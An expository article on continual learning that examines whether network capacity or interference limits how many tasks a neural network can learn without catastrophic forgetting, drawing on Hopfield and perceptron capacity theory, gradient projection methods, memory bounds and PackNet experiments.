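# Network capacity and the number of tasks a neural network can learn without forgetting

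## What capacity, tasks and forgetting mean, and how they are measured

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, most of them weights on the connections between its units. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Normally, all the examples are available from the start and the training procedure mixes them. In continual learning, the network trains on one task at a time, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Networks trained this way tend to get much worse at the earlier tasks, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

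According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 instead showed drastic forgetting, even after a small amount of new training.

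A model with only two weights can forget a task even when it has the capacity for both tasks it is trained on. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0). Gradient descent on task A raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). Training on task B then changes only w₁, since x₂ is zero, and stops at (1, 0.5). The output for task A is now 1.5, which is wrong. Yet the weights (1, 0) solve both tasks, and training that alternates between A and B converges to them.

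Researchers disagree about whether large networks forget for the same reason. Some think a network runs out of capacity as tasks accumulate. Others think new training disrupts weights learned for earlier tasks, even when plenty of capacity remains. Still others think size matters less than whether the network is given the identity of the current task.

### Three settings

van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, sorted experiments by what the network knows at test time. In task-incremental learning the task's identity comes with the input, so the network can keep a separate set of output units, called a head, for each task. In domain-incremental learning the labels stay the same while the inputs change, for example when a network learns to classify objects indoors and then outdoors. It gets no task identity, but does not have to work it out either. In class-incremental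 learning each task brings new classes, and the network must choose among all the classes so far without knowing which task an input belongs to.

The same data can be used in every setting. Researchers split MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Given a picture of a 6, the network chooses between 6 and 7 in the task-incremental setting, between "first of its pair" and "second of its pair" in the domain-incremental setting, and among all ten digits in the class-incremental setting. Van de Ven and Tolias also used ten tasks of Permuted MNIST, in which each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. The table gives their average test accuracy for ordinary sequential training, with no protection against forgetting, and for joint training on the data from all tasks.

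| Setting | Split MNIST, sequential | Split MNIST, joint | Permuted MNIST, sequential | Permuted MNIST, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 87.2% | 99.7% | 81.8% | 97.7% |
| Domain-incremental | 59.2% | 98.4% | 78.5% | 97.6% |
| Class-incremental | 19.9% | 97.9% | 17.3% | 97.6% |

Joint accuracy barely changes across settings, but sequential accuracy on Split MNIST falls from 87% with task identity to 20% in the class-incremental setting. These averages understate forgetting because they include the task the network has just learned. If the network classifies that last pair of digits almost perfectly, its accuracy on the four earlier pairs averages about 84% with task identity, about 49% (no better than chance) in the domain-incremental setting, and close to zero in the class-incremental setting.

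How much a network must learn to handle ten tasks depends on the setting, so a claim that it can hold ten tasks means little unless the setting is known. On Permuted MNIST, ten task-incremental tasks are ten separate ten-way choices, each with its own head. Ten domain-incremental tasks are a single ten-way choice that the network must get right under ten different pixel shuffles. Ten class-incremental tasks are one choice among a hundred classes, because the network must identify both the digit and the shuffle.

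### The benchmarks

Even within one setting, papers that use the same benchmark can differ in the number and size of its tasks. Each task in Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels differently, so the benchmark can have any number of tasks. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses 30, while *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) uses six. Rotated MNIST rotates the images instead of shuffling them. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with five tasks, at rotations of 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees. Neighbouring tasks in this version have a good deal in common, whereas tasks made by random shuffling share nothing in their pixel layout.

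Split CIFAR-100 divides CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, into tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 20 tasks of five classes from it, while *Formalizing Forgetting* uses six tasks of ten classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, with 500 images per class for training and validation. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) divides it into ten tasks of 20 classes. Li and colleagues used only 150 of the classes but split them into 30 tasks of five.

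The amount of training per task also varies between studies. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for five passes through each task's data and De Lange and colleagues for up to 70, while the experiments in *Formalizing Forgetting* used only one. This directly affects the results. In the single-pass experiments, forgetting rose sharply with the amount of data per task and then levelled off. More data meant more weight updates on the new task, which gave the weights more chances to move away from values that suited the earlier tasks.

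### Four measures of performance

Nearly all the usual measures come from one table. After each task, the experimenter tests the network on every task so far and records the accuracies. Here is such a table with invented figures for three tasks, in per cent:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 70 | 93 | – |
| Task 3 | 55 | 75 | 94 |

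Write $a_{t,i}$ for the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. The definitions below are those of Mirzadeh and colleagues. Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i}$$

In the example it is (55 + 75 + 94) / 3, or 74.7%. Average forgetting compares each earlier task's best accuracy before the final stage, written $p_i$ for task $i$, with its accuracy at the end:

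$$F = \frac{(p_1 - a_{T,1}) + (p_2 - a_{T,2}) + \dots + (p_{T-1} - a_{T,T-1})}{T-1}$$

Task 1 fell from 95 to 55 and task 2 from 93 to 75, so forgetting is (40 + 18) / 2, or 29 percentage points. The last task does not count, since nothing came after it. Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, that is, how well the network did on each task just after learning it:

$$LA_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i,i}$$

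This gives (95 + 93 + 94) / 3, or 94%. Joint accuracy is the accuracy of the same kind of network after training on the combined data of all the tasks, so measuring it takes a separate run. Suppose that run gives 92%, with every task above 90%.

When accuracy on each task is highest right after training on that task, average accuracy equals learning accuracy minus $(T-1)/T$ times forgetting. In the example, that is 94 − ⅔ × 29 = 74.7. This relation is useful for checking published tables. It also shows that a low average can come from forgetting or from never having learned the tasks well, which average accuracy alone cannot distinguish. Van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case of two networks that both average 50% on two tasks, one because it completely forgot the first task and the other because it was too rigid to learn the second.

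Definitions of forgetting differ slightly between papers. De Lange and colleagues measure the drop from the network's accuracy when it first learned the task, not from its peak accuracy. Forgetting is then negative if later training improves accuracy on an earlier task. In their comparison, this happened with one method that stores old examples and trains on them again (−1.11 points). Some papers instead report backward transfer, which is the same kind of change with the sign reversed.

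### LeNet-5 and ResNet-18

Two image classifiers, both convolutional networks, span much of the range of network sizes in this literature. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image, and each filter produces one channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. The number of channels is the layer's width, and the number of layers is the network's depth.

| | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 |
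|---|---|---|
| First layer | 6 filters, 5×5 | 64 filters, 7×7 |
| Later convolutions | one layer of 16 filters, 5×5 | 16 layers of 3×3 filters, widening from 64 to 512 channels |
| Fully connected layers before the output | 120 units, then 84 | none |
| Features passed to the output layer | 84 | 512 |
| Skip connections | none | around each pair of 3×3 layers |
| Parameters | 61,706 | about 11 million |

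Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T built LeNet-5 in 1998 to recognise handwritten digits. Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet*, a textbook chapter, describes the modern version layer by layer. The first convolutional layer has six filters with 156 parameters, and a pooling step then halves the height and width of its output maps by averaging neighbouring values. The second convolutional layer has 16 filters with 2,416 parameters, and another pooling step leaves 400 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every unit, maps these to 120 units and has 48,120 parameters. The next layer, with 84 units, has 10,164 parameters, and the ten outputs have 850. The 120-unit layer holds 78% of all the parameters, while the two convolutional layers together hold 4%.

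*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-18 as the smallest of a family of networks. Its first layer and a pooling step are followed by eight blocks of two 3×3 convolutional layers each. The first two blocks have 64 channels, and the number doubles every two blocks, reaching 512 in the last two. The network then averages each of the 512 channels over the whole image and passes the results to the output layer. The convolutional filters have about 11 million weights in total, nearly 180 times as many as LeNet-5, and three quarters of them are in the last two blocks. A skip connection adds a block's input x to the result of its layers, F(x), so the block outputs F(x) + x. If a block isn't useful, training can push its weights towards zero, and the block then passes on its input almost unchanged.

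Networks called LeNet-5 or ResNet-18 don't always have these exact parameter counts. The 1998 LeNet-5 had sparser wiring between its convolutions, trainable pooling and a different kind of output unit, and current versions vary in their activation functions. For small images, experimenters often shrink the first filters of ResNet-18 to 3×3 and drop the first pooling step. A slimmed ResNet-18 common in continual learning has about a third of the channels in each layer, and so roughly a million parameters. In task-incremental learning, giving each task a separate head also increases the count. Nine extra ten-way heads add 7,650 parameters to LeNet-5, increasing its size by 12%.

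Comparing the two networks changes depth, width, skip connections and parameter count all at once, and the benchmark can bias the comparison further. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, Dive into Deep Learning reports that one fixed shuffle of the pixels lowered LeNet's accuracy from almost 90% to about 86%. LeNet's convolutional filters work on neighbouring pixels, which are no longer related after a shuffle. The order of the inputs doesn't matter to a fully connected network, so its accuracy doesn't fall. A convolutional network therefore starts Permuted MNIST at a disadvantage that is unrelated to forgetting.

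### Four measures of capacity

Capacity is what a network can represent at once, and researchers measure it in ways that do not always agree. The parameter count is the easiest measure to obtain and the crudest, because it does not reflect how the weights are arranged or what they already store.

*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) defines used capacity as the percentage of a network's parameters that at least one learned task activates. If that figure is 60%, the remaining 40% are free for new tasks. This measure suits methods that assign particular weights or units to each task, but it treats each weight as either used or free.

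A direction is a combined change to many weights, and it is free if moving along it leaves the outputs on old tasks unchanged. In the two-weight model, task A uses both weights, so neither is free afterwards. One direction is still free, because raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount keeps the output for (1, 1) at 1. Changing each weight by 0.5 in this way moves the model from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), which solves task B without affecting task A. No free direction then remains, and the model is saturated, meaning that it cannot learn a new task well without changing its outputs on old ones. Counting free weights would have placed saturation after task A, when the model could still learn task B.

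Capacity can also be measured in bits. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) puts the capacity of a network with $d$ parameters at about $d \cdot \log_2(1/\delta)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the effective precision of each parameter. At eight useful bits per parameter, LeNet-5 could store about half a million bits and ResNet-18 about 88 million. Effective capacity is much lower because many different weight settings give the same function. The formula is best read as an upper limit, and converting it to a number of tasks would require knowing how many bits a task takes up.

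### The joint ceiling and the sequential ceiling

None of these measures converts neatly into a number of tasks, so it helps to count directly the tasks that reach a fixed accuracy. The joint ceiling is the largest number of tasks a network can learn to that accuracy when it trains on all of them together. The sequential ceiling is the largest number it can learn one at a time and still perform to that accuracy on all of them afterward.

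If the bar is 90% in the three-task example, the joint ceiling is at least three, because the joint run cleared the bar on all three tasks. The sequential ceiling is one, because task 1 had already dropped to 70% after the second task. This gap points to interference, meaning damage to an old task from a weight change made for a new one. Lack of capacity cannot explain the gap, because the same network held all three tasks when their data was mixed. A shortage of capacity would show up in the joint ceiling, as a number of tasks beyond which even mixed training falls below the bar.

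Li and colleagues use joint training to test whether a network has enough capacity for a sequence of tasks. They argue that any network with a fixed number of parameters can learn only a limited number of distinct tasks, and that if joint training already fails on a sequence, failure under sequential training is no evidence of forgetting. The argument rests only on the parameters being finite, so it doesn't give the limit for a particular network. Finding that limit takes experiments, and the result will depend on the benchmark, the setting and the chosen accuracy. The limit under sequential training also depends on the training method. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that are important for earlier tasks, may raise it without adding weights.

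Published results seldom include either ceiling, but average and joint accuracy often allow a rough estimate. Van de Ven and Tolias trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ten tasks of Permuted MNIST in the domain-incremental setting. It averaged 97.6% when trained jointly and 78.5% when trained sequentially. If the required average is 95%, its joint ceiling is ten or more tasks and its sequential ceiling is below ten. A far smaller network shows signs of both limited capacity and forgetting. With 32 units per layer on the five tasks of Rotated MNIST, Mirzadeh and colleagues measured a learning accuracy of 95.5%, a joint accuracy of 91.2% and an average accuracy of 65.9%. The four-point gap between learning and joint accuracy may well reflect limited capacity, since the network did better on the tasks singly than on all five at once. The 25-point gap between joint and average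 accuracy came from learning the tasks in sequence.

A high joint ceiling shows that the network can represent all the tasks, but a low one is weaker evidence that it can't, because training may have missed a good setting of the weights. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" documents such a failure on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A plain 34-layer network, without skip connections, had an error of 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer one. Its error was also higher on the training data, which rules out overfitting, where a network fits quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new images. Yet the deeper network could have matched the shallower one exactly by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input through unchanged. Adding skip connections, with no extra parameters, cut the 34-layer network's error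 to 25.0%.

The same problem can occur with LeNet-5. Dive into Deep Learning reports that with a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.1, the network stayed near chance on Fashion-MNIST for the first two to four passes through the data and reached only about 73% accuracy after ten. With a rate of 2.0, the same 61,706-parameter network reached between 88% and 90% after 30 passes. An experimenter who stopped the slow run early could easily have blamed the low accuracy on the network's size.

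Task sequences raise the same doubt. On Tiny ImageNet, De Lange and colleagues found that joint accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when they replaced a network of 3.5 million parameters with a deeper one of 6.6 million. A shortage of parameters doesn't explain this drop. These are test accuracies, and the group saw overfitting in several of its networks, so both overfitting and harder optimisation may have contributed.

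## The case that a network has room for only so many tasks

A network with finitely many weights can't learn an unlimited number of unrelated tasks. To quantify this limit, theorists have studied simple networks under strong assumptions about what the networks must learn. One well-studied case is associative memory, in which a network stores patterns and recalls each one from a damaged copy.

### The Hopfield network

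Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, introduced a model that became the standard example. It has $n$ units, each with the value +1 or −1, and a weight between every pair. A pattern is one setting of all the units, such as the black and white pixels of an image. In the form given by Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, the weights that store $p$ patterns are

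$$W_{ij} = \frac{\xi_i^1 \xi_j^1 + \xi_i^2 \xi_j^2 + \dots + \xi_i^p \xi_j^p}{n}$$

where $\xi_i^1$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern 1, and so on. Each new pattern adds a term to the sum. The term is positive if the two units agree in that pattern and negative if they differ. For recall, the network starts from a damaged pattern and updates one unit at a time, giving it the sign of the weighted sum of the other units. If the damage is slight, the units settle into the stored pattern.

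This works perfectly with a single stored pattern, but further patterns add noise. When the units match pattern 1, unit $i$ receives its correct value, $\xi_i^1$, plus a contribution from all the other patterns. If the patterns are random, this contribution averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p/n}$. The unit flips to the wrong value if the noise opposes the correct value and is larger than 1. At $p = 0.138n$ the standard deviation is 0.37, so about 0.4% of units flip at first, and their errors then disturb other units.

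Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how many random patterns a very large network can store. Up to about 0.138 patterns per unit, the network settles close to the stored pattern, with about 1.5% of units wrong at the limit. Above that limit, the states that resemble stored patterns vanish. Recall without any errors has a lower limit of $n/(2\ln n)$ patterns for a network of $n$ units. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 138 patterns with a few errors each, or about 72 with none.

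Beyond the limit, the network loses all its patterns at once, including the newest. Zenke and Laborieux point out that researchers also call this collapse catastrophic forgetting, although image classifiers that forget old tasks still learn the new one well. One remedy is to shrink all the weights slightly whenever a new pattern arrives, so that old patterns fade before the noise reaches the critical level. The network can then keep learning indefinitely, but it holds only the recent patterns, so it has no more room than before.

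The figure of 0.138 also depends on the design of the network. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) reviews a generalised Hopfield network whose capacity can grow faster than the number of units. One version can store $n^2/(6\ln n)$ patterns, or about 24,000 for 1,000 units. But the network keeps a separate vector for each pattern, so 24,000 patterns take up 24 million numbers, compared with a million weights in the original model.

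### Two random patterns per weight

Hopfield's rule is only one way of choosing weights, and another might store more patterns. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the maximum number of patterns that any choice of weights could store in a perceptron, a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its $N$ inputs. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) gives this limit as $2N$ for large $N$ when the patterns and their labels are random, and good training algorithms can reach it.

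A counting argument leads to the same limit. There are $2^p$ ways to label $p$ patterns with +1 or −1. If the patterns have no special alignment, the number of labellings that a perceptron can produce is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{k}$$

At $p = 2N$, a perceptron can produce exactly half of all labellings. The fraction falls sharply around that point. With 100 weights, a perceptron can produce more than 99.9% of the labellings of 150 patterns, but less than 0.1% of the labellings of 250.

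No choice of weights can beat this limit, so it applies to both joint and sequential training. If each task consists of 100 random examples, a perceptron with 1,000 weights can learn at most about 20 tasks, and it may retain far fewer if it learns them one after another.

Training each unit of a Hopfield network as a perceptron raises the limit from 0.138 to about two patterns per unit. According to McAlister and colleagues, Robins and McCallum used a perceptron-style rule in 1998 and exceeded the old limit. The greater capacity prevented the collapse, but later batches of patterns still wiped out earlier ones, as happens in an image classifier.

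### Counting directions in a layer

The way training changes a layer limits how many tasks a network can learn without forgetting. Suppose a layer multiplies an input $x$ with $d$ components by a weight matrix $W$. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the error at the layer's output. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of $x$, so training on a task can change each row of $W$ only within the span of the task's inputs to that layer.

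A weight change $\Delta W$ alters the output for an old input by $\Delta W x_{\text{old}}$. This is zero if every row of $\Delta W$ is perpendicular to $x_{\text{old}}$. If the columns of $M$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the old inputs, then replacing the gradient $G$ with

$$G' = G - GMM^{\top}$$

removes exactly the part that would disturb old tasks. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) uses this argument to prove that its updates leave the outputs of earlier tasks unchanged. In a deep network the argument applies layer by layer, since an unchanged output from one layer is an unchanged input to the next.

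In the two-weight model from the previous section, task B's gradient points along (1, 0). This projection turns it into (0.5, −0.5), which lies along the model's one free direction. Moving the weights along that direction solves both tasks.

Now suppose that each task's inputs span $r$ directions, that no task's directions overlap with those of the others, and that the network may never change its weights along a protected direction. After $T$ tasks it has protected $Tr$ directions out of $d$, so

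$$T \le \frac{d}{r}$$

If tasks share an output layer and each has ten classes and uses ten directions, one per class, then LeNet-5, which passes 84 features to that layer, has room for eight tasks, and ResNet-18, which passes 512, has room for 51. ResNet-18 has nearly 180 times as many parameters but room for only about six times as many tasks, because the limit depends on how many features reach the output layer. If each task had its own output layer, new training wouldn't change the old output weights, and the limit would come from earlier layers.

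### Giving each task a fixed share

Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces*, divided a network's features among tasks before training. For $T$ tasks and $m$ features in the last hidden layer, their method generates $m$ random perpendicular directions and gives each task $\lfloor m/T \rfloor$ of them. The network projects its features onto the current task's directions before classifying, so it needs the task's identity at test time. They suggest doubling the layer's width to fit twice as many tasks with the same number of directions each.

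On 20 tasks of Permuted MNIST, the method averaged 86.6% accuracy, compared with 50.6% for ordinary sequential training and 91.3% for joint training. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units, which left about a dozen directions per task, evidently enough for a ten-class task.

The same division worked less well in ResNet-18. It raised average accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 only from 42.6% to 50.3%, compared with 71.0% for joint training. Forgetting was still 21 percentage points, because tasks with separate directions in the last layer continued to interfere in earlier layers. Chaudhry and colleagues then stored one old example per class for retraining and constrained the weight matrices so that gradients from different tasks stayed nearly perpendicular in earlier layers too. Accuracy rose to 64.3% and forgetting fell to seven points.

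### Gradient Projection Memory

A fixed share may be too much for one task and too little for another. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) instead measured the directions each task used. Their method trains on the first task without restrictions, then passes 100 to 300 training examples through the network and records the inputs to each layer. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions of these inputs by how much of their total squared length each one accounts for. The method stores the smallest set of directions that together account for a threshold share of that total, usually between 95% and just under 100%. During later tasks, it removes the part of each gradient that lies along stored directions. After each task, it adds only the directions it hasn't already stored.

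This allows tasks to share directions. If each task needs $r$ directions and every task after the first finds $s$ of them already in memory, the number that fit is

$$T = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{d-r}{r-s} \right\rfloor$$

With ten directions per task, the earlier illustration becomes:

| Directions already in memory for each later task | Tasks on LeNet-5's 84 features | Tasks on ResNet-18's 512 features |
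|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8 | 51 |
| 5 of 10 | 15 | 101 |
| 8 of 10 | 38 | 252 |
| 9 of 10 | 75 | 503 |

If later tasks need no new directions at all, this calculation sets no limit.

Saha and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on ten Permuted MNIST tasks and counted the new directions each task added. The network used one output layer for all ten tasks and received no information about which task an input came from.

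| Weight layer | Inputs | New directions, tasks 1 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 784 | 81, 71, 70, 61, 57, 50, 46, 41, 35, 31 | 543 |
| Second | 100 | 60, 22, 11, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 |
| Output | 100 | 41, 19, 11, 7, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 88 |

If every task had needed as many new directions as the first, the second layer would have had room for only one task and the output layer for two. The network learned all ten, with an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 96.7% for joint training. Its second layer was full after the sixth task, but the other layers could still change. Accuracy on a task fell by about three points after the network learned it. It must therefore have been close to 97% just after training on that task, so filling one layer did not noticeably hold back new learning.

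The counts could have fallen even if the tasks had little in common. As the memory fills, it covers more of any new input, so each new task needs fewer additional directions to reach the threshold.

In a larger network trained on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, the results were closer to the strict limit. The last layer shared by all tasks had 2,048 inputs, and each task added between 93 and 113 directions. At that rate, the layer would fill after about 20 tasks. The tasks shared more directions in the third convolutional layer, where the first task added 197 and each later one added only 14 to 74. That layer still ended up 92% full. Saha and colleagues raised the threshold from 97% to 99.7% over the sequence of tasks, which increased the later counts.

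This network had almost no forgetting, but its average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 79.6% for joint training, so it had learned the tasks less well in the first place. This result is consistent with saturation but isn't conclusive, because joint training also lets the tasks help shape one another's features.

Overlap between tasks can also prevent learning. If a new task's inputs to a layer lie entirely within the stored directions, its gradients do too, and projection removes them completely. *TRGP* (2022) analyses this problem, and *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that projection methods can break down when tasks' inputs overlap heavily. A stored direction saves room only if the new task can use the old weights along it or has its own head to use the same features differently.

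Later methods relax the protection for this reason. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) selects some of the frozen directions and lets the new task adjust the weights along them, with a penalty to limit the damage. In language models, *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Orthogonal-Subspace Adapter Tuning in LLMs Continual Learning* (2025) trains small added modules, adjusts their size during training, and penalizes each task's directions for not being perpendicular to earlier ones. The limit of $d/r$ no longer holds strictly for methods like these, since they permit some change to what earlier tasks use.

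### How much memory any learner needs

Protecting directions is only one strategy, and another might avoid the limit. In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) studied what is possible for any learner. In their model, the learner visits $k$ tasks once each. It can draw unlimited examples from the current task but carries only a fixed number of bits on to the next, which must hold everything it keeps, including weights, stored examples and records of which weights to protect. At the end it must have an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every task, without being told which task it is being tested on. Chen and colleagues assume that a single function from a known class fits all the tasks perfectly.

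They proved that for some classes the learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{k\,v\,b}{\epsilon}$$

bits. Here $b$ is the number of bits that describe one example, and $v$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of examples that its functions can label in every possible way. Doubling the number of tasks doubles this minimum.

The final function takes only on the order of $vb$ bits to write down, however many tasks there are. The learner needs more memory than that because the details it must keep depend on tasks it hasn't seen yet. In a simplified version of the proof, the possible inputs fall into $k$ blocks. Each of the first $k$ tasks contains a few points from its own block, all labelled 1. A last task then contains many points from one of the blocks, all labelled 0. To separate the 1s from the 0s in that block, the learner must have stored the earlier points from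 it. The last task could use any block, so the learner has to store the points from all of them.

This limit therefore applies to the number of tasks a network can learn in sequence. A network could have enough weights to represent a function that solves every task, but too little memory to find that function in one pass. Repeated passes remove most of the extra memory requirement. With $c$ passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm replaces the factor $k/\epsilon$ with roughly $(k/\epsilon)^{2/c}$. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, the factor is 10,000 for one pass, 100 for four passes and 10 for eight, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. This reduction requires a learner that may output functions from outside the original class, as neural networks can.

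Chen and colleagues conclude that learning tasks in one pass without forgetting essentially requires a new device for each task. Their proof establishes this for worst-case classes, but they did not show that image classification is one of them. Their bound also leaves out constant factors, so it can't be used to calculate how many tasks LeNet-5 or ResNet-18 can learn without forgetting.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, represented each task by the set of weight settings that perform well enough on it. A learner that never forgets must choose a setting that is in the set of every task so far. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a learner needs what they call perfect memory. It must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every distinct kind of solution that still fits all the earlier tasks.

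The reason is that a future task might rule out every solution except one that the learner has discarded. Their simplest version of the theorem assumes that, for every kind of solution, there could be a task that only that kind solves. The requirement may be much weaker when future tasks resemble past ones. Chen and colleagues also point out that the result implies a memory bound only for learners that must output a function from the original class, and that this bound is only about $vb$ bits. It doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

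Knoblauch and colleagues also argue that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their example, a linear model with a limit on its prediction error, is unconvincing because linear inequalities define each task's set of solutions. A learner that kept all the inequalities could find a common solution in polynomial time by linear programming. The search may well be hard for neural networks, but it can be hard even for a single task. NP-hardness also concerns computing time and doesn't limit how many tasks a network has room for.

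### Random tasks and real ones

The limits for Hopfield networks and perceptrons assume random patterns, which a network can only memorise. Real labels usually follow from regularities in the data, so one set of weights can serve many examples. In the Permuted MNIST experiment by Saha and colleagues, the network had 89,400 weights and each of the ten tasks had 54,000 training images, which makes about six images per weight across all the tasks. Each image had one of ten labels instead of one of two. Joint training still reached 96.7% accuracy on test images, which the network could not have memorised. Gardner's limit of two patterns per weight applies strictly only to a single perceptron, but the comparison shows how far real tasks can be from random ones.

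How fast a network fills up also depends on how much the tasks have in common. Saha and colleagues trained the same slimmed ResNet-18 on two sequences of tasks. The first had five dissimilar datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, house numbers, and letters in various typefaces. The second had 20 tasks of five classes each from miniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The five datasets used 78% of the maximum memory, and the 20 miniImageNet tasks used 76%. Each of the five datasets therefore used, on average, about four times as much memory as a miniImageNet task, even though their threshold for storing directions was lower. Saha and colleagues expect the size of the network to limit how many such tasks it can learn.

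They also tested a LeNet-5 with wider layers, including 500 features before the output instead of 84. It learned 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, each made up of five related classes and with its own head. Average accuracy was 57.7% with about one point of forgetting, while training a separate network for each task gave 61.0%. Neither figure is high, so this experiment doesn't show that a small network can learn 20 tasks to a demanding standard. But using one network instead of 20 lowered average accuracy by only 3.3 points, a net difference that includes any benefit from shared features.

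## How networks that reserve weights for each task fill up

Some methods assign weights or units to each task and then freeze them, so later training can't damage what the network has already learned. When such a network fills up, it keeps its accuracy on old tasks but learns the new task less well. In an ordinary network, a shortage of capacity is hard to distinguish from interference, because either can lower accuracy on earlier tasks. Weight-reserving methods avoid this confusion and so show directly how many tasks fill a network, although the number also depends on how many weights each method assigns to a task.

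### Pruning and freezing in PackNet

PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik introduced in 2018, makes room for new tasks by pruning, which means removing weights that contribute little. As De Lange and colleagues describe it, the network learns each task in two rounds. In the first round, PackNet trains all the weights that are still free, while frozen weights from earlier tasks take part in the computation but don't change. It then removes a set percentage of the free weights in each layer, choosing those closest to zero. In the second round, it retrains the remaining free weights and then freezes them. The removed weights are available to the next task.

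After each task, a mask records which weights the network is using. To classify an image from task 1, the network switches off every weight added later, so its predictions on task 1 do not change. The task each image belongs to must therefore be known, and each task has its own output head.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and each task keeps 27.1% of those still free. Task 1 keeps 271 and leaves 729. Task 2 keeps 198 of these and leaves 531, and task 3 keeps 144 and leaves 387. In general, if each task keeps a share $q$ of the free weights, the fraction still free after $n$ tasks is

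$$(1-q)^n$$

The fraction never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to be useful:

| Share of free weights each task keeps | Free after 5 tasks | Free after 10 tasks | Tasks until about 3% is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 33 |
| 19% | 35% | 12% | 17 |
| 27.1% | 21% | 4% | 11 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so a small network and a large one fill at the same rate if they use the same pruning percentage, as De Lange and colleagues point out. Size determines how many weights each task gets. If each task takes 27.1% of the weights still free, the eleventh task would get about 700 weights in LeNet-5 and about 126,000 in ResNet-18. A larger network can hold more tasks if the small share left for late tasks is still enough to learn them, or if every task can be learned with a smaller percentage from the start.

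### Forty tasks in one network

To decide how many weights a task would keep, De Lange and colleagues first pruned 90% of the free weights in each layer and checked whether accuracy on the new task was at least 80% of what unrestricted training achieved. If it wasn't, they multiplied the pruning rate by 0.9 and tried again. The first task needed two reductions, which brought the rate down to 72.9% and left the task with 27.1% of the weights.

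One test of PackNet's capacity split Tiny ImageNet into 40 tasks, each with five classes and 2,000 training images. The network had six convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It was saturated after task 11, when 3% of the weights were still free according to the formula. By the same formula, task 40 gets about four new weights, plus its own head.

They then added a very different task, recognising house numbers in street photographs, to see whether the network could still learn something new. The table compares PackNet with several other methods. HAT reserves units instead of weights, iCaRL stores old examples for retraining, and MAS (memory aware synapses) penalises changes to important weights.

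| Method | Average after 40 tasks | Forgetting after 40 tasks, in points | Accuracy on house numbers | Average after all 41 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 67.5% | 0.0 | 26.6% | 66.5% |
| HAT | 63.3% | 0.0 | 81.4% | 63.7% |
| iCaRL | 67.1% | 1.5 | 82.3% | 61.9% |
| MAS | 60.4% | 8.5 | 88.4% | 35.9% |
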